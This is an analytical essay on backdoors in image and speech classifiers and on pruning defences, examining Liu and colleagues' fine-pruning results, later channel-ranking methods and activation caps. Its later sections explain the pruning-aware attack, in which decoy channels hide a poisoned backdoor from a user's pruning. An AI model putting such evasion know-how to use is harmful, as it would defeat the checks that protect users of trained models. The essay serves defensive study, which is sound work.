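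### A noise pattern in spoken digits

The speech network recognises the digits 0 to 9. It is an AlexNet, an architecture designed for photographs, with five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. It can process sound because its input is a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment.

The trigger is a particular noise pattern added to the recording. The noise mixes with the speech, unlike a sticker, which replaces the part of the picture underneath it. The attack is targeted, but the attacker's chosen answer depends on the spoken digit. It is the next digit up, or 0 for a 9.

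The data set was much smaller than the one for faces, with 300 training recordings of each digit and 1,684 test recordings in total. Liu and colleagues added 300 recordings that contained the noise and had the wrong labels, about 9% of the enlarged training set, and retrained the network. Clean accuracy was 99%, but the attack success rate was only 77%. They pruned the fifth convolutional layer, which has 256 channels.

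Liu and colleagues' speech attack followed its original less closely than their face attack did. They describe the original speech attack as assuming an attacker who had no training data and could only modify a finished network. Their own attacker had the training data and full control of the training. The pruning result therefore applies to a backdoor learned from poisoned data, and a backdoor inserted after training might use different channels.

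### A Post-it note on traffic signs

The third attack is the untargeted one that Gu and colleagues used for their activation maps. The trigger is a Post-it note on the sign, and the attack succeeds if the network assigns the sign to either of the two wrong classes.

Liu and colleagues used 6,889 training images and 1,724 test images of US traffic signs. For every training image, they added a copy with the trigger and a randomly chosen wrong label, so half of the final training set was poisoned, a far larger share than in the speech attack. The network reached 85% accuracy on clean images and an attack success rate of 99.2%.

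The architecture was Faster R-CNN, which has to find the signs in a picture before classifying them, whereas the face and speech networks only had to classify. Liu and colleagues again pruned the fifth convolutional layer. In the version that Gu and colleagues describe, two parts of the network use this layer's 256 channels: one proposes regions that might contain a sign, and the other classifies each region. Removing a channel takes it away from both parts, so pruning can make the network miss signs as well as misclassify them.

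### Converting the range to channels

In a layer with 256 channels, 68% is about 174 channels and 82% is about 210, so the backdoor failed when about 46 to 82 channels were left. For the face network, the same range means roughly seven or eight of every ten channels had been pruned.

Liu and colleagues plot a curve for each attack but give the thresholds only as a range across all three. The lowest and highest thresholds belong to different attacks, and at most one of them is the face attack. So at least one of the two 256-channel networks must have had a threshold of about 174 or about 210 channels, and the other's could have been anywhere in that range.

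The thresholds are also less exact than they look as two-digit figures, because the paper describes them as the points where the success rate drops without specifying how large a drop counts. If a success rate fell from 98% to 35% while the user removed 20 channels, the threshold could be anywhere in that span, which is about 8% of the layer. That is more than half the width of the range from 68% to 82%.

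These figures show how much pruning a user would have needed, not how many channels carried each backdoor, because they count every channel removed up to the threshold, including those that neither clean nor triggered inputs activate. Removing a fixed 20% or 30% of a layer, as later researchers did, would have taken out only 51 or 77 of these 256 channels and left all three backdoors working.

Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at the threshold, so a user who pruned up to the 4% limit would have passed the threshold in all three networks. The paper reports the attack success rates at the stopping point but not how many channels had been removed by then. That number must have been at least as high as each network's threshold and could have been much higher.

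### What was left at the 4% limit

The table shows the three networks before pruning and at the stopping point. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated score each network would get if the trigger made it equally likely to output any class.

| Attack | Classes | Clean accuracy before pruning | Attack success rate before pruning | Attack success rate after pruning | Rate if triggered inputs got random answers |
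|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1,283 | 97.8% | 99% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Speech | 10 | 99% | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 85% | 98% | 35% | 59% |

The paper gives slightly different starting rates for two of the attacks. The face attack starts at 100% in the description of the attack and 99% in the pruning results, which the table uses. The traffic-sign attack starts at 99.2%, 99.1% or 98%, depending on the passage, while the speech attack always starts at 77%. Differences of about one point matter little next to drops of more than 60 points, but it would be unwise to base an argument on the last digit of any of these figures.

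Liu and colleagues call the pruned networks "immune to backdoor attacks", which is a fair description of the face network. Its attack success rate rounds to 0%, which could still mean a few dozen successes among the 12,830 test images, but random answers would put about ten in the target's class anyway. In the speech network, however, the attacker still gets the intended digit about one time in eight.

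Ordinary mistakes can't easily explain that 13%. At the stopping point, the speech network misclassified about 5% of clean recordings, and only some of those mistakes would land on the next digit up. The noise may make the digits harder to recognise even without a backdoor, and if it made them completely unrecognisable, random answers alone would produce about 10%. If the network got the other 87% of triggered recordings right, a weak backdoor survived, but if it got most of them wrong, the noise was badly disrupting recognition. The paper reports only the attack success rate for this attack, not accuracy on triggered recordings, so we can't tell which happened.

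For traffic signs, that accuracy can be calculated from the formula. With clean accuracy at about 81%, an attack success rate of 35% means that the network classified 0.65 × 81%, or about 53%, of triggered signs correctly, up from less than 2% before pruning. The sticker still kept accuracy well below the 81% achieved on clean signs.

Some of that damage probably had nothing to do with the backdoor. In the earlier experiments by Gu and colleagues, the sticker produced an attack success rate of about 9%, by the same formula, on a network with no backdoor. If it had the same effect here, a pruned network with no backdoor would classify about 74% of the triggered signs correctly. The actual pruned network classified 53% correctly, so by this estimate the backdoor accounts for 21 additional errors per 100 signs. The estimate is rough because its baseline comes from a different, unpruned network,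 and a network that has lost most of a layer may misclassify more signs when any sticker is added. Pruning a network with no backdoor by the same amount and testing it with the sticker would have settled this, but Liu and colleagues report no such test.

The 4% limit also allowed a different relative increase in errors in each task. It let the speech network's error rate on clean recordings rise about fivefold, from about 1% to 5%. The error rate nearly tripled in the face network, from 2.2% to 6.2%, and grew by about a quarter in the traffic-sign network, from 15% to 19%. A speech user willing to accept only a doubling of errors would have had to stop pruning after losing one point of accuracy, and the paper doesn't report the attack success rate at that point.

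### Why the results may differ

After fine-pruning, which is pruning followed by fine-tuning, the attack success rate was also highest for traffic signs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attack being untargeted. Any mistake on a triggered sign counts as a success, which makes the attacker's task easier and the defender's harder. This explanation applies equally well to pruning alone.

The last column of the table shows how large this effect can be. Suppose pruning removed the attacker's control in all three networks but left each unable to interpret triggered inputs. The face attack would then score almost zero and the traffic-sign attack 59%, although pruning had the same effect on both networks. The real results follow the same order, with faces lowest and traffic signs highest, so at least part of the gap between 0% and 35% could come from the scoring and the number of classes,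 and not from where the backdoors sat.

The attack's goal may also affect which channels a backdoor needs. The face network doesn't have to identify who is wearing the sunglasses, because the backdoor's target is always the same person. The other two backdoors depend on the true class as well as the trigger, and training may have combined the two in channels that clean inputs also activate. If so, pruning to a 4% limit would leave many of those channels in place.

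This explanation partly fits the results. The success rate fell by 64 points in the speech network and 63 in the traffic-sign network, and only the face backdoor disappeared. The explanation groups the speech attack with the traffic-sign attack, even though the speech attack is targeted. But a backdoor that depends on the true class could still detect the trigger through a few separate channels, and pruning those would disable it completely. The success rates alone can't show how these two networks combined the information.

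The speech attack was also much weaker before pruning. Almost a quarter of triggered recordings didn't produce the attacker's digit even in the intact network, perhaps because 300 poisoned recordings were too few to teach it ten different substitutions. A weak backdoor might fail after less damage, which would make pruning look more effective than it was. But starting strength alone doesn't explain the results, because pruning entirely removed only the strongest attack, on faces, while the traffic-sign attack began almost as strong and kept the highest success rate.

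The amount of poisoning doesn't explain the difference in any simple way either. The traffic-sign network was trained on a triggered copy of every image in its training set, and its backdoor was the hardest to remove, so heavier poisoning might spread a backdoor over more channels. But the random wrong labels also made that set unlike the other two, and nobody varied the share of poisoned images while keeping the rest of the attack the same.

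The triggers also differ in size and position. The sunglasses cover the eyes and take up a large part of a small picture (Chen and colleagues used images of 47 × 55 pixels). They appear in nearly the same place every time because the faces are aligned. A few channels might be enough to detect something so large and regular. The Post-it note is small and appears at many places and scales, so the network may have to detect it from edges and colours that also occur on clean signs. In the earlier experiments, for example, the note was yellow, like most US warning signs.

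The noise pattern in the speech attack is hard to compare with the image triggers because it has no outline and its effect on the spectrogram depends on the speech it mixes with. The speech attack has a specified answer, like the face attack, but depends on the true class, like the traffic-sign attack. This mix of similarities and differences makes it hard to tell which features of a trigger matter.

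A trigger's appearance doesn't by itself determine whether pruning works. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, retrained the sunglasses backdoor with different hyper-parameters, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate. Pruning then failed, because clean inputs also activated the backdoor channels. Pruning's complete success against the face attack may therefore be due as much to the hyper-parameters used there as to the sunglasses.

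Liu and colleagues report one backdoored network for each attack, so we can't tell how much their results would have varied between training runs. The choice of test inputs matters much less. The two smaller data sets have around 1,700 test inputs, so a different choice should shift the rates by only one or two percentage points, far too little to explain the difference between 13% and 35%.

It is impossible to separate these explanations with only three networks, because the data set, architecture, number of classes, trigger, amount of poisoning and attacker's goal all change from one attack to the next. Liu and colleagues could have tested the effect of the goal more directly. Gu and colleagues had trained six backdoored traffic-sign networks, one targeted and one untargeted for each of three stickers. Liu and colleagues evaluated only the untargeted attack, because their face and speech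 attacks were already targeted. Pruning a targeted network with the same sticker as well would have changed the goal while keeping the architecture, pictures and trigger the same.

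## Does the sharp fall show that few channels carry the backdoor?

In all three attacks that Liu and colleagues studied, the backdoor kept working through most of the pruning and then failed abruptly. This doesn't show that the user had just reached a small group of channels that carry the backdoor, because the curve can be exactly the same whether five channels carry it or 60. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the backdoor stops working once the user has pruned enough channels.

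### What the position of the fall shows

The sharp fall after pruning 68% to 82% of the layer shows only where the last channels the backdoor needed were in the ranking. Suppose a layer has 256 channels and only one carries the backdoor. If that channel is 200th in the ranking, the backdoor survives until pruning has removed 78% of the layer. If it is 30th, the backdoor fails at 12%.

The position of the fall does put an upper limit on how many channels the backdoor needed. The backdoor still worked just before the threshold, when a 256-channel layer had between 46 and 82 channels left, so those channels were enough to run it. But clean accuracy was also close to its original level at that point, so the same channels were enough to recognise spoken digits, and by this measure the normal task is as concentrated as the backdoor.

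### Two backdoors with the same curve

The steepness of the fall doesn't show that few channels carry the backdoor either, though it looks like better evidence. Even if the attack success rate collapses while the user removes a handful of channels, those channels may not hold the backdoor, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical layer of 256 channels, rank 1 is the quietest on clean images and rank 256 is the most active. When the trigger is present, each surviving carrier adds one point to the score of the attacker's class. The network misclassifies a triggered image if these points exceed the lead the true class would otherwise have. This lead is bigger for some images than others, so they need more surviving carriers to be misclassified.

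In both cases, the user removes the quietest channels first. In case A, the backdoor has five carriers, at ranks 196, 198, 200, 202 and 204. A fifth of the images need one surviving carrier, a fifth need two, and so on up to five. In case B, the backdoor has 60 carriers, at every second rank from 100 to 218. A fifth of the images need eight surviving carriers, a fifth need nine, and so on up to 12.

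| Channels removed | Carriers left, case A | Carriers left, case B | Attack success rate in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5 | 60 | 100% |
| 195 | 5 | 12 | 100% |
| 196 | 4 | 11 | 80% |
| 198 | 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 200 | 2 | 9 | 40% |
| 202 | 1 | 8 | 20% |
| 204 | 0 | 7 | 0% |

In case B, the user removes 48 carriers before the attack success rate starts to fall, because the remaining 12 are enough for every image. After the user removes the channel at rank 204, the seven carriers left are too few for any image, because every image needs at least eight. The attack success rate falls in the same five steps, at the same five ranks, as in case A.

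How sharply the attack success rate falls depends on how the carriers are spaced in the ranking and on how much the images differ in the number of surviving carriers they need. If every image in case B needed the same minimum of ten surviving carriers, removing the one channel at rank 200 would take the rate from 100% to zero, the sharpest fall possible, even though 60 channels carry the backdoor. If the five carriers in case A were at ranks 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200, the rate would decline gradually over most of the pruning. The steepness of the curve therefore doesn't show whether the backdoor has few carriers or many.

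The surplus in case B is plausible, although real carrier channels won't all contribute equally. The usual training loss keeps falling as the labelled class's lead over the other classes grows, so training can keep strengthening a backdoor long after it works on every triggered training image.

The speech attack is harder to explain this way. It succeeded only 77% of the time before any pruning, so some recordings were presumably just above the threshold and others just below. Losing even a few channels that carry the backdoor should therefore have lowered the success rate early in the curve. A long flat stretch there is better evidence that the channels removed first didn't carry the backdoor than the same stretch in the face network, where the attack started at almost 100%.

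### Tests that would separate the cases

The easiest test is to plot the average score of the attacker's class on triggered images. This score can fall while the attacker's class stays ahead, whereas the attack success rate changes only when an image's predicted class changes. In case A, the carriers' contribution to the score stays at five points until rank 196. In case B, it starts at 60 points and falls steadily from rank 100. A researcher who planted the backdoor already has the triggered images and could record both curves in the same run.

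Another test is to prune only the nine channels at the fall, ranks 196 to 204, from the intact network. In case A, this removes every carrier and the backdoor stops working. In case B, it leaves 55 carriers and the success rate stays at 100%.

Removing the nine channels at the fall can reveal that a backdoor has many carriers if most of them are spare, but not if the backdoor needs nearly all of them. Suppose that in case C there are 40 carriers, at ranks 196, 198, 200, 202 and 204 and at every rank from 206 to 240, and that the backdoor needs between 36 and 40 of them to survive, depending on the image. The ordinary pruning curve is again the same. Removing the nine channels disables this backdoor, as it does in case A, although case C has eight times as many carriers.

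Pruning in random order distinguishes all three cases. Suppose the researcher removes a random half of the layer's channels, measures the attack success rate, and averages over many repetitions. In case A, two or three of the five carriers usually survive, enough for the attack to work on about half the images. In case B, about 30 of the 60 survive, far more than the attack needs on any image. In case C, about 20 of the 40 survive, far too few for the attack to work on any image.

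A researcher can also test directly whether a few channels are enough to cause the misclassification. The researcher records the suspected channels' activations on a triggered image, then runs the clean version of that image with the recorded values substituted in those channels alone. If the network now outputs the attacker's chosen class, those channels can produce the misclassification by themselves. The table shows the attack success rate in each test.

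| Test | Case A: 5 carriers | Case B: 60 carriers, most of them spare | Case C: 40 carriers, nearly all needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove only ranks 196 to 204 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove a random half of the layer | about 50% | about 100% | about 0% |
| Copy ranks 196 to 204 from a triggered image into a clean one | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Random pruning is also relevant to the separation claim. In case B, the random-order curve would fall after about 213 removals, when about ten of the 60 carriers were left. Pruning the quietest channels first produced the fall after about 200. These results are nearly the same, so ranking channels by clean activation did almost nothing to single out the carriers. A late, sharp fall can therefore appear even when a channel's clean activation has little to do with whether it carries the backdoor. Without the random-order curve, we can't tell how much the ranking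 contributed.

Random pruning also removes channels that clean images need, and a network that can no longer recognise a stop sign may misclassify it with or without a sticker. The researcher could avoid this by shuffling only the channels that a user would remove before clean accuracy drops. Liu and colleagues report none of these tests, although each needed only the networks and inputs they already had.

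Another control requires training a new network in the same way but without poisoned data, then pruning it in the same order. If this network can also lose about 195 of its 256 channels without harm, most of the 68% to 82% has nothing to do with the backdoor. If it can lose only 100, the other 95 need explaining. Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison either, but others have counted dormant channels in clean networks.

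### How many channels are dormant without a backdoor?

The number of inactive channels ranges from none to most of the network, depending heavily on how the network was trained. Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network with seven convolutional layers on clean CIFAR-10 images. They counted a channel as inactive if its output never exceeded a trillionth at any position on any training image, which is a much stricter standard than a low average output.

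They compared several training methods, including ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. They also varied the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Penalty strength | Inactive channels | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
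| SGD | 0.00001 | 0% | 10.5% |
| SGD | 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% |
| SGD | 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% |
| Adam | 0.00001 | 48% | 10.7% |
| Adam | 0.0001 | 71% | 10.5% |
| Adam | 0.001 | 85% | 13.1% |

Two of these networks have the same test error, 10.5%, but one has no inactive channels, while 71% of the Adam network's channels are inactive. A user who pruned the quietest channels first could remove most of the Adam network's channels before reaching any that it uses. If each network had a backdoor carried by five channels ranked just above the unused ones, the fall would come almost at once in the first network, but only after 71% of channels had been pruned in the Adam network.

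The figures in the table cover all seven layers. Mehta and colleagues also give figures for the last convolutional layer alone, on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The share of unused channels in that layer ranged from 1% to 85%, depending on the training settings. They measured this share using the scale factor that batch normalisation applies to each channel, which gives almost the same totals as using activations.

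Their explanation is that a channel which responds to few images gets few updates from the classification task, while the penalty shrinks its weights at every step. If the penalty is strong enough, the channel eventually stops activating. The same could happen to a channel that responded only to a trigger, since only poisoned images would keep it active. Strong regularisation might therefore eliminate channels that carry the backdoor weakly, leaving fewer that carry it. That is speculation, but if it is right, the number of channels carrying a backdoor depends on the training method as well as on the attack.

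Easier tasks also left more channels inactive. When Mehta and colleagues rendered images of 30 kinds of object, 70% of channels were inactive with a plain background and 57% with a cluttered one. With Adam and the same kind of penalty, the share was 71% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100, and the effect disappeared on ImageNet. The speech attack used an architecture designed for a thousand kinds of photograph to tell ten spoken digits apart, so a large share of inactive channels would be unsurprising there even without a backdoor.

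*Network Trimming* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2016) measured how often each channel outputs zero in a clean ImageNet network, VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers. In the last of these layers, channels output zero 93% of the time on average, across all positions and images. This doesn't establish that the network has much more dormancy, because a channel that responds only to dogs is also zero almost everywhere, and the network still needs it to recognize dogs.

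Hu and colleagues' pruning results confirm that these channels were not all idle. In the first round, they removed 24 of the layer's 512 channels and 619 of the 4,096 units in the next layer. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.1%, which would already have exceeded a 4-point limit. Retraining more than made up the loss, and after six rounds the layer had 390 channels left and accuracy was above the original. Since the network could adapt between rounds, this doesn't show that it never used the 122 removed channels.

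Measurements from fully connected layers vary just as widely. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the share of dead units in one such layer rose from 14% to 24% on CIFAR-10 during the last phase of training, and from 20% to 56% on CIFAR-100. The harder task had more dead units, the reverse of what Mehta and colleagues found in convolutional layers. Most of the units were inactive for some classes and active for others. A user whose clean images left out the classes that activate such a unit would mistake it for a dormant one.

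At the other extreme, *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) found no dead neurons in classifiers with 12 to 24 hidden units that distinguished pairs of handwritten digits. There were still none after 95% of the weights were removed. Networks this small may need all their units.

Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence about one of the three tasks in the 2018 tests, face recognition. In a separate experiment, they trained a face network on clean data, pruned its dormant channels, trained a backdoor into the remaining ones and then put the pruned channels back. About 84% of the last layer's channels stayed dormant on both clean and triggered faces, yet clean accuracy was 97.4%. The network therefore used only about 16% of the layer to recognise 1,283 people and the sunglasses that served as the trigger. Since a face network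 of this kind can have so many channels that do nothing, pruning could plausibly have removed many of them before it reached the original backdoor.

### Counts from other ways of ranking channels

The curves don't show that few channels carry the backdoor, but later papers often assume it. In 2026, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* still referred to "the fact that backdoor functionality is concentrated in a few neurons". The best support for that claim comes from methods that rank channels in other ways and disable a backdoor by removing far fewer of them.

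Wu and Wang's 2021 method ranks channels by how sensitive the network is to small changes in their weights. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, the attack success rate became low once they had pruned more than 5% of the network's 4,810 neurons, or about 240. That is a much smaller share than 68%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 5% is a share of the whole network and the 68% is a share of one layer. The 240 channels are more than Liu and colleagues had removed from a layer of 256 when the backdoor failed.

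Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, reached lower counts with a different method. They first trained the backdoored network to get 500 clean images wrong, until its accuracy was no better than chance. They then froze the damaged weights and tried to restore the accuracy by learning a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each filter. They treated filters whose multipliers fell close to zero as suspect and pruned them from the original network.

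In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, pruning 41 neurons cut the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 0.2%. For the Trojan attack, which uses a different trigger, pruning 48 neurons cut the success rate from 99.9% to 2.2%. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. Across 12 attacks, the number of neurons pruned ranged from 28 to 155. If the network had the 4,810 neurons that Wu and Wang count, that is 0.6% to 3.2% of them. Li and colleagues concluded that only a few neurons are responsible for a backdoor, and that more complex attacks tend to create more of these neurons.

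These results are much stronger evidence than the 2018 curves. A backdoor that 41 removals disable can't be anything like case B, where the user has to remove at least 53 carriers to stop the backdoor completely. The results don't rule out case C, where many channels contribute and losing a few is enough to break the backdoor. Li and colleagues also pruned as many neurons as clean accuracy allowed, so some of the 41 may have had nothing to do with the backdoor.

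The counts also depend on the method's settings. Wu and Wang tested their method on a backdoor triggered by a faint pattern blended into the whole image. They varied how far the method could change the weights and how many steps it took to search for the most damaging change. The table shows four of the eight combinations.

| Largest change allowed | Search steps | Neurons pruned | Attack success rate |
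|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 159 | 65.2% |
| 10% | 5 | 235 | 1.1% |
| 40% | 1 | 233 | 0.5% |
| 40% | 10 | 296 | 31.3% |

Pruning 296 neurons left a much stronger backdoor than pruning 233, so the longer list must have omitted carriers that the shorter one included. Wu and Wang attribute this to the larger changes, which made more neurons look suspicious and the real carriers harder to pick out. They also suspect that some sensitive neurons are unrelated to the backdoor, since a clean network has sensitive neurons too, though to a lesser degree.

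Li and colleagues ran the same method against the same type of attack, also on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. They pruned only 42 neurons and reduced the attack's success rate to 0.5%, almost the same rate Wu and Wang reached by pruning 233. Either the two networks held the backdoor in very different numbers of channels, or at least one of the counts includes many neurons that didn't matter. In both cases, a single count is a poor guide to how many channels generally carry a backdoor.

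Counts for a whole network are also limited because a trigger's signal has to pass through every layer, so blocking it in one is enough. Wu and Wang showed this in a small network for handwritten digits. Removing two neurons from the second layer reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. When they pruned the fully connected layer instead, removing 150 neurons still left a success rate of 4.4%, and clean accuracy fell to 92.5%. The same backdoor looks much more concentrated in the second layer than in the fully connected one. A low count for the whole network may therefore describe only the layer where the backdoor is most concentrated.

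### How well do the rankings find the channels that respond to the trigger?

A ranking can also miss channels that carry the backdoor, and recent comparisons suggest that this is common. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* compared the neurons that several methods select with those that respond most to the trigger. It looked at the layer just before the classifier, which in a ResNet-18 holds one averaged value for each channel of the last convolutional layer. The paper describes the methods' precision as low. Reconstructive pruning did comparatively well on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, where its top-ranked neurons included many of the strongest responders, but poorly on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

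The same paper proposes a better estimate that needs only clean images. The estimate is the smallest shift in that layer's values that would push every clean image into the attacker's class, and it resembles the change that the trigger causes. The researchers then used this estimate to choose 20% of the neurons to prune.

After pruning, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 still averaged 46% over six attacks, although the pruning should have been more than enough to remove each backdoor if a few strongly responding neurons carried it. The rate fell to 0.3% for IAB, which generates a different trigger for each image, but only to 88% for LIRA, which uses a learned trigger that is hard to see. Clean accuracy dropped by three points on average, so some of the removed neurons also helped classify clean images.

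Some backdoors may have survived pruning because channels well beyond the top fifth of the layer also carried them, or because the estimate ranked some important channels too low. Even a perfect estimate of the trigger's effect on each channel could rank them too low, because it leaves out the weights that later layers apply. The IAB result fits the concentration claim, but the LIRA result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few strongly responding channels always carry the backdoor.

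Older rankings did worse in a broader comparison. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) tested pruning methods on 288 combinations of attack, architecture, data set and share of poisoned images. With 100 clean images per class, the median attack success rate was 17% after Wu and Wang's method and 81% after reconstructive pruning. With two images per class, the figures were 51% and 71%. Li and colleagues had reported an average of 5% for reconstructive pruning in their own CIFAR-10 tests, so the low counts from those tests come from conditions that suited the method.

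Dunnett and colleagues state the assumption behind all such methods, that "specific subsets of convolutional components are responsible for backdoor behaviours", and cite the 2018 pruning experiments among the evidence for it. But a subset needn't be small, and their own method allows most channels to serve both the normal task and the backdoor. It prunes only among the channels that matter mainly to one of them. The median attack success rate after this pruning was about 4% with 100 images per class and 6% with two.

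That improvement shows that pruning can remove many of the backdoors that survived the older methods. The older rankings missed important channels, so their failures aren't evidence that too many channels carried the backdoors for pruning to work.

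## How can a backdoor share channels with clean inputs?

Dormant-channel pruning can only find a backdoor in channels that clean inputs barely activate. After pruning worked against their first three attacks, Liu and colleagues asked whether an attacker who expected pruning could train a backdoor into the channels that clean inputs already use. They built this "pruning-aware" attack for the same three tasks, and pruning could no longer remove the backdoor from any of the networks without ruining them.

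### Taking away the spare channels

In an ordinary attack, the network learns the backdoor with all its channels available, including those that the normal task hardly uses. In the pruning-aware attack, the attacker first trains the network on clean data, prunes its dormant channels much as a careful user would, and then trains the smaller network on poisoned data. Clean inputs activate the channels that remain, so the backdoor has to share them.

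The smaller network may not have room for both tasks. If clean accuracy or the attack success rate is too low, the attacker puts a channel back and trains again, and repeats this until both are acceptable. The attacker also chooses how many channels to prune at the start.

The attacker can't hand over the pruned network because the user specified the architecture. The last step therefore restores the pruned channels with their old weights and lowers their biases so that they stay at zero on clean inputs. The lower biases are presumably needed because training on poisoned data can also change earlier layers, so a restored filter's inputs may differ from those that previously kept its output at zero.

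Liu and colleagues call the restored channels "decoy" neurons. They argue that the decoys wouldn't make a user suspicious, because an honestly trained network would have the same weights in those channels and would leave them dormant too.

### Why pruning removes the decoys first

The user ranks channels by mean clean activation and prunes the decoys first because their mean is zero. The attacker never sees the user's validation images, but they come from the same distribution as the training data, so the attacker and the user should largely agree on which channels are idle.

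Removing a channel that outputs zero doesn't change the network's output. So once the decoys are gone, the user has the network that the attacker trained on poisoned data, with its backdoor intact. After that, every channel the user removes is one that clean inputs activate.

The table shows another invented layer with ten channels, in a network that starts with 95.0% clean accuracy and a 99% attack success rate. As before, the last two columns of each row give the results after removing the channels in that row and all rows above it.

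| Channel | Mean clean activation | Mean activation with trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (decoys) | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 99% |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 89.5% | 99% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 7.2 | 74.0% | 96% |
| 9 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 41.0% | 60% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 9.5 | not removed | not removed |

Removing channel 7 lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points. A user who will accept a drop of at most 4 points restores the channel and stops, having pruned 60% of the layer without weakening the backdoor. The backdoor relies on channels 8, 9 and 10, the three that clean inputs activate most.

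### What happened in the three networks

In the face network, about 84% of the last convolutional layer's channels stayed dormant on both clean and triggered faces. Liu and colleagues report a similar pattern in the other two networks, where only about 15% of channels were active for speech and 3% for traffic signs. In layers of 256 channels, that is about 38 channels and 8 channels, respectively. The table compares these networks with the ordinary attacks before any pruning.

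| Network | Channels active under the pruning-aware attack | Clean accuracy, ordinary attack | Clean accuracy, pruning-aware | Attack success, ordinary attack | Attack success, pruning-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | about 16% | 97.8% | 97.4% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Speech | about 15% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77% | 78% |
| Traffic signs | about 3% | 84.9% | 82.0% | 99.1% | 89.9% |

The attacker lost almost nothing by sharing channels in the face and speech networks. In the traffic-sign network, the attack success rate fell from 99% to 90%. By the untargeted formula, the network classified about 8% of triggered signs correctly, compared with under 1% after the ordinary attack. Clean accuracy was also about three points lower, although the paper's text describes it as the same for both attacks. Eight channels may be too few to handle both clean and triggered inputs well, but Liu and colleagues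 give no results with other numbers of channels, so we can't tell whether a few more would have restored the lost performance.

They then pruned all three networks as a user would. In the face network, clean accuracy had already fallen below 23% by the time the attack success rate dropped. A user with a 4% limit would have stopped long before that, after removing at least the decoys. The decoys made up 84% of the layer, while pruning at most 82% had been enough to sharply reduce the success rate of each of the three ordinary backdoors.

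In the face result, the channels that respond most to clean faces were enough to run the backdoor. Pruning removes these channels last, and the network still classified triggered faces as the target when it had too few channels left to recognise most people. Under the separation claim, the backdoor would instead depend on the channels that respond least to clean faces. The backdoor also worked with fewer channels than the normal task needed, which isn't surprising, since giving every triggered face the same label is easier than telling 1,283 people apart.

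In the speech network, clean accuracy and the attack success rate fell gradually together. Pruning until the attack success rate reached 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% in the ordinary attack, and left the network getting fewer than half of the spoken digits right.

The traffic-sign backdoor kept a high success rate throughout, even as clean accuracy fell. General damage to the network doesn't easily explain this. The success rate for an untargeted attack compares accuracy on triggered and clean signs, so a network that did equally badly on both would score zero. The pruned network must have kept doing much worse on signs with the sticker.

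The activation maps show that clean and triggered inputs activate the same small group of channels, but a few of those channels could still have served mainly the backdoor and responded only weakly to clean inputs. Pruning would have removed such channels right after the decoys and lowered the attack success rate before it lowered clean accuracy, but this didn't happen in any of the three networks.

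### Suppression and strength of activation

How can one channel serve both purposes? Liu and colleagues suggest two ways, and the invented layer above includes both.

The trigger may suppress a channel that clean inputs activate, as with channel 9, which falls from 2.4 to 0.1. A filter can have negative weights for the trigger's features, which push its weighted sum below zero, and ReLU then sets the sum to zero. If channel 9 mainly supports the true class, that class loses support and another class may score higher.

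Suppression is probably enough for an untargeted attack, where any wrong answer counts. In a targeted attack, the attacker's class has to get the highest score every time. An activation can't fall below zero, so suppression can only remove support that was already there. Unless the attacker's class is the usual runner-up, the backdoor probably needs something else to raise that class's score.

The backdoor may also depend on how strongly a channel responds. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so channel 8 can have activations around 1.6 on clean inputs and around 7.2 on inputs with the trigger. Suppose a unit in the next layer multiplies this activation by 1, adds a bias of −4 and applies ReLU. An activation of 1.6 gives −2.4, which becomes zero, while 7.2 gives 3.2. The unit therefore responds only to the trigger, even though clean inputs also activate channel 8.

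A backdoor could therefore share channels with clean inputs in the last convolutional layer but use separate units in the next layer. Pruning only the convolutional layer, as Liu and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal those units.

The same kind of unit could also detect a combination of channels. When the trigger is present, two channels might each stay within their normal range but both be high at once, which never happens on clean inputs.

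Liu and colleagues didn't test which of these mechanisms their networks used. One could test this by capping every channel at the highest value it reaches on clean inputs. This would disable a backdoor that relied on unusually strong activations, but not one that relied on suppression or on an unusual combination of normal values.

Later researchers have capped activations as a defence. *MM-BD* (2022) observes that a backdoor makes some neurons in each layer abnormally active, and limits their activations to weaken the backdoor. *UNIT* sets a separate cap for each neuron and reports better results than seven other defences against 14 attacks. Caps would also work against a backdoor that uses separate channels, because a cap on a channel that is dormant on clean inputs holds it near zero, which is nearly the same as pruning it. These results therefore don't show that the backdoors worked through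 the strength of activations in shared channels.

*UNIT* also tested a simpler version of its defence that applied the same rule to every neuron, such as a cap just above 98% of that neuron's clean values. This version was inadequate against more advanced attacks, which the paper attributes to differences in how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor. Part of the backdoor signal might also have been within the neurons' normal range, where a loose cap has no effect.

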